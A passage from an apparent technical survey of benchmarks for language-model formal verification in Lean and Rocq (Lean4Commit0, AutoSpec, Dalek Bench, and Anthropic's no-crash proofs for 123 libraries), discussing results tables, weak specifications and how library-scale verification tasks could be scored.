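These dependencies complicate scoring. If an evaluator counts failed functions, a model can lose a point for every caller of a single weakly specified function. To locate the fault, the evaluator can replace the model's specification of removeElement with the reference specification and check dequeue again. Shared lemmas cause the same problem, because a dozen proofs may depend on the lemma that removing an element shortens an array by one.

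Some specifications describe several functions at once. For example, a compression library should return the original data after compressing and decompressing it. That requirement is weak by itself, because two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it.

### Lean4Commit0

In August 2026, Li and colleagues introduced Lean4Commit0, a benchmark based on 108 open-source libraries, of which 65 are in Python, 17 in Rust, 15 in C or C++ and 11 in Java. They selected several core functions from each library and expressed their expected behaviour, including relations between functions, in Lean. The model gets the function signatures, specifications and theorems, and must write 511 function bodies and 519 proofs across the benchmark, on average just under five of each per library.

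This is specification-guided code generation. The model writes new Lean versions of the selected functions, so a success doesn't verify the original Python or Rust code.

Each library is one task, which counts as solved only if Lean accepts the complete solution and the code follows any instruction about the algorithm. Li and colleagues ran each combination of model and method once, with limits of $30 and three hours per library. They compared a plain agent, an agent told to write the program before the proof, and their own workflow, P³, which plans the two together.

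| Model | Plain agent | Program first, then proof | P³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 13.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.3% | 11.1% | 15.7% |

The best result is 24 of 108 libraries. P³ beats the better alternative by only five or six libraries for each model, but it does so for all four models.

A further experiment suggests why joint planning helps. When Opus 4.7 planned only the code in advance, it solved 13.9% of the libraries, fewer than when it wrote the program without planning first. Li and colleagues suggest that functions which look reasonable separately can be hard to connect in a theorem about both. One task has three search functions, and one of its theorems requires the forward and backward searches to agree on whether a byte occurs. Only P³ solved this task with Opus 4.7.

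The same model and workflow solved 74.6% of VERINA, but the drop to 22.2% could occur even if library functions were not much harder. If a model had a 74% chance of completing each of five functions with its proof, and the chances were independent, it would complete all five only 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the time. Functions in the same library are probably similar in difficulty, which would raise that figure, so these functions may be somewhat harder than VERINA's. Reporting the share of theorems proved within each library, as well as the share of libraries completed, would help separate the effect of harder functions from the effect of having to complete them all.

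### What the library specifications can miss

Li and colleagues checked the specifications in three ways:

- They ran the original library on test inputs and required every result to satisfy the Lean specification.
- They altered the original code and counted how many altered versions the specification rejected. The average was 98.6%.
- A language model scored the specifications from 1 to 5 for whether they say anything substantial about the functions. The average was equivalent to 82.7%.

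A library entered the benchmark if it passed the first check and averaged at least 80% on the other two. One that rejected every altered version could therefore qualify with a review score of 3 out of 5.

The specifications printed for Fabric, a Python library for running commands on remote machines, have a fault of the kind these checks can miss. Fabric's settings have levels, so that a value chosen at run time takes precedence over a default. Two theorems connect the functions set and get:

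- after set stores a value for a key, at any level, get returns that value;
- if set stores a value at a lower level and then another at a higher level, get returns the second value.

The second theorem is redundant, because the first already applies to every call of set. The first also conflicts with the purpose of levels. If a user overrides a setting and the program then stores a default for it, get should still return the override, but the theorem requires the default. A program that respects levels therefore fails the first theorem, whereas always returning the latest value satisfies both. Running the original library would reveal the error only if a test stored a default after an override.

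Each theorem looks sensible alone. An auditor has to read them together and try sequences of calls that neither theorem mentions explicitly.

### Mechanical translation in the 2026 AutoSpec

Lean4Commit0 has no formal link between the original code and the Lean theorems. Li and Wang (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, create one by translating Rust programs into Lean with conventional software. They then write a specification for each translated program by hand, and an agent has to prove that the program meets it. (This AutoSpec is not the 2024 tool for C programs.)

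They avoid translation by a language model because it can cause "semantic drift", in which the Lean version no longer behaves like the original. For example, a model translating a faulty removeElement might correct it without anyone noticing. The proof would then be about the corrected version, while users kept running the faulty one. A mechanical translator applies the same rules to every program.

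Some of those rules still change what the program means. Li and Wang replace floating-point numbers with exact rational or real numbers, and often replace fixed-size integers with unlimited ones. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 is exactly 0.3 in the translated program but not in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The proofs therefore don't cover rounding errors, and many don't cover overflow. But these differences are documented and predictable, so they are easier to allow for than a language model's mistakes.

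The benchmark has 159 programs, averaging 171 lines of Rust. Agents had 100 tool calls per program, except one model, which had 400. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | 93 smaller programs | 66 larger programs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2% | 50.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.8% | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.1% | 3.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

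Opus 5.5 also proved every theorem in the Rust-Prover study, which likewise translated Rust into Lean. The programs in that study were much shorter and the budget was larger, so the two results are compatible. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that the best score on Lean4Commit0, from Opus 4.7, may already be well below what current models can do.

Each AutoSpec item is a self-contained program, not a library, and the translator doesn't support several features that real Rust libraries use, including generic types and unsafe code. But the proofs are long enough to need some of the organization that proofs about a library would need. Opus 5.5's successful proofs contained 30 theorems per program on average, and the longest chain of theorems, each depending on the one before, averaged six.

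### Finding the relevant definitions

In a large project, a model can fail because it never finds a useful lemma that already exists. Li and Wang studied this by comparing the files whose lemmas agents cited with the files the agents had opened or come across in other tool output during the run.

During the task, Opus 5.5 had come across only 6.1% of the files it cited from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so it probably already knew most of the lemmas it used from them. It had come across 62.8% of the files it cited from Aeneas, the less familiar library that supports the translated Rust programs. A company's private code would presumably be more like Aeneas, or harder, since a model can't have learned it in training.

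Li and Wang then gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a guide with a map of relevant lemmas, some ready-made lemmas and templates for proofs about loops. The guide contained no solutions to the benchmark. The model solved 34 of the 142 programs it had previously failed, raising its total from 17 to 51. Some of that gain could come from the second attempt, but the model also searched more efficiently. In its successful runs, it cited 43.2% of the Aeneas files it came across, up from 10.5%.

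The guide didn't help with any of the 34 graph programs, so finding lemmas was not the only obstacle. The result means that a library benchmark's documentation and search tools are part of the task, so an evaluator should keep them the same for every model and report them with the score.

### Repository benchmarks with fixed code

VeruSAGE, a 2025 benchmark, uses open-source Rust systems that people had already verified in Verus. Li and colleagues class it as a proof-only benchmark. One advantage over Lean4Commit0 is that the existing proofs show that the specifications are consistent with the code. But projects that people have managed to verify may be easier to verify than most.

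Dalek Bench uses the same kind of source material in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) derives the benchmark from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library used in the messaging app Signal. Tan's agent divides a proof into smaller goals and uses feedback from Lean to repair its attempts at them. On a small set of vericoding tasks, the full system had a success rate of 69.2%, compared with 46.2% for direct repair by the same model. Tan describes the preliminary results on Dalek Bench as weak and concludes that the agent needs a better way to judge its progress and choose its tools. Those results are from May 2026, so they are poor evidence of what newer models can do.

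### Proofs for 123 real libraries

Work outside benchmarks has gone further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from fuzz tests, which are small programs that run a library on many generated inputs to find crashes. A fuzz test already defines failure, but it can try only some of the inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test's expected result into a theorem about every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 fuzz tests. Each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proof assistant Rocq checked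 the proofs.

This approach avoids much of the difficulty of writing specifications, but the resulting theorems usually don't require the code to return the right answer. For example, a removeElement that always returned an empty array would satisfy a no-crash theorem, unless the test also contained an assertion about the output.

The project also produced some stronger results. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, meets the published standard. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, and prepared fixes for them.

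The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, in a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the risks that the proofs don't cover. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may have other bugs, since the theorems cover only the chosen test programs.

Working on compiled code removes one common gap, which is that a proof about a program may not cover the runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover. A theorem about a complete compiled program has to account for the runtime too, because the compiled program includes it.

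The 123 libraries are strong evidence that agents can do useful verification on real software, but the figure isn't a benchmark score because it counts successes without giving the number of targets attempted. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it couldn't prove, so some attempts failed. Claude could also patch the code, whereas a proof generation task keeps the code fixed. A benchmark would give every model the same targets and budget.

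An evaluator could build a proof task from the published material by freezing the original code, including both the proved and unproved targets, and setting a budget. Targets with real bugs would need a separate category, in which the right answer is an input that causes a failure. The evaluator would also have to treat the published proofs as possible training data for later models.

### Which of the six tasks carry over

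| Task | Usable at library scale? | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | yes | the library's own tests |
| Proof generation | yes | the verifier, with code and specifications fixed |
| Specification-guided code generation | yes | the verifier on the whole library, with hidden tests to catch weak specifications |
| Specification inference from code | partly | comparison with what the code does now |
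| Specification generation | not yet | no reliable rule |
| End-to-end verifiable generation | not yet | no reliable rule for the specification |

Specification generation is hard to score because two good sets of specifications can divide responsibilities among functions differently. One specification of removeElement might require k to be in range, while another might return the array unchanged when k is out of range. An evaluator who compared only this function would count the two as different, although dequeue behaves the same with either. The evaluator could instead compare the specifications of the functions that users call directly, but these may depend on data types that the model defined itself. Proving two such sets equivalent would first require a way to translate between their data types.

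A more practical rule would use callers that the model hasn't seen. The evaluator would first require a proof that the reference library meets the model's specifications, to catch any that the code doesn't satisfy. The evaluator would then try to verify several correct callers against those specifications. If removeElement's postcondition fixed only the length, the verification of dequeue would fail, revealing the weakness. This rule would still miss any weakness that doesn't affect the chosen callers, and a failure could instead mean that the prover was too weak. Reference proofs for the callers would only partly solve this second problem, because they might depend on how the reference specifications are written.

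When the aim is to preserve existing behaviour, a tool can generate the specification from the existing program. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool called rocq-dove, which generates a theorem from a Rocq program that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. It then grades a model's translation and proof against that theorem, so nobody has to write a specification for each program. Theorem Labs argues that the method can extend to much of the work on large codebases, because many new features preserve the behaviour of existing ones. But if the original program has a bug, a correct translation has to reproduce it, just as a specification that a model infers from a single faulty function can include the fault.

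End-to-end generation has the same scoring problem as specification generation. An English description of a library also leaves much more undecided than a description of one function, so the evaluator would have to fix at least the public functions and their types for tests to run. Until there is a reliable way to judge the specifications, the evaluator can report how many libraries pass the tests and how many the verifier accepts, but the accepted libraries may include some whose specifications are nearly empty.
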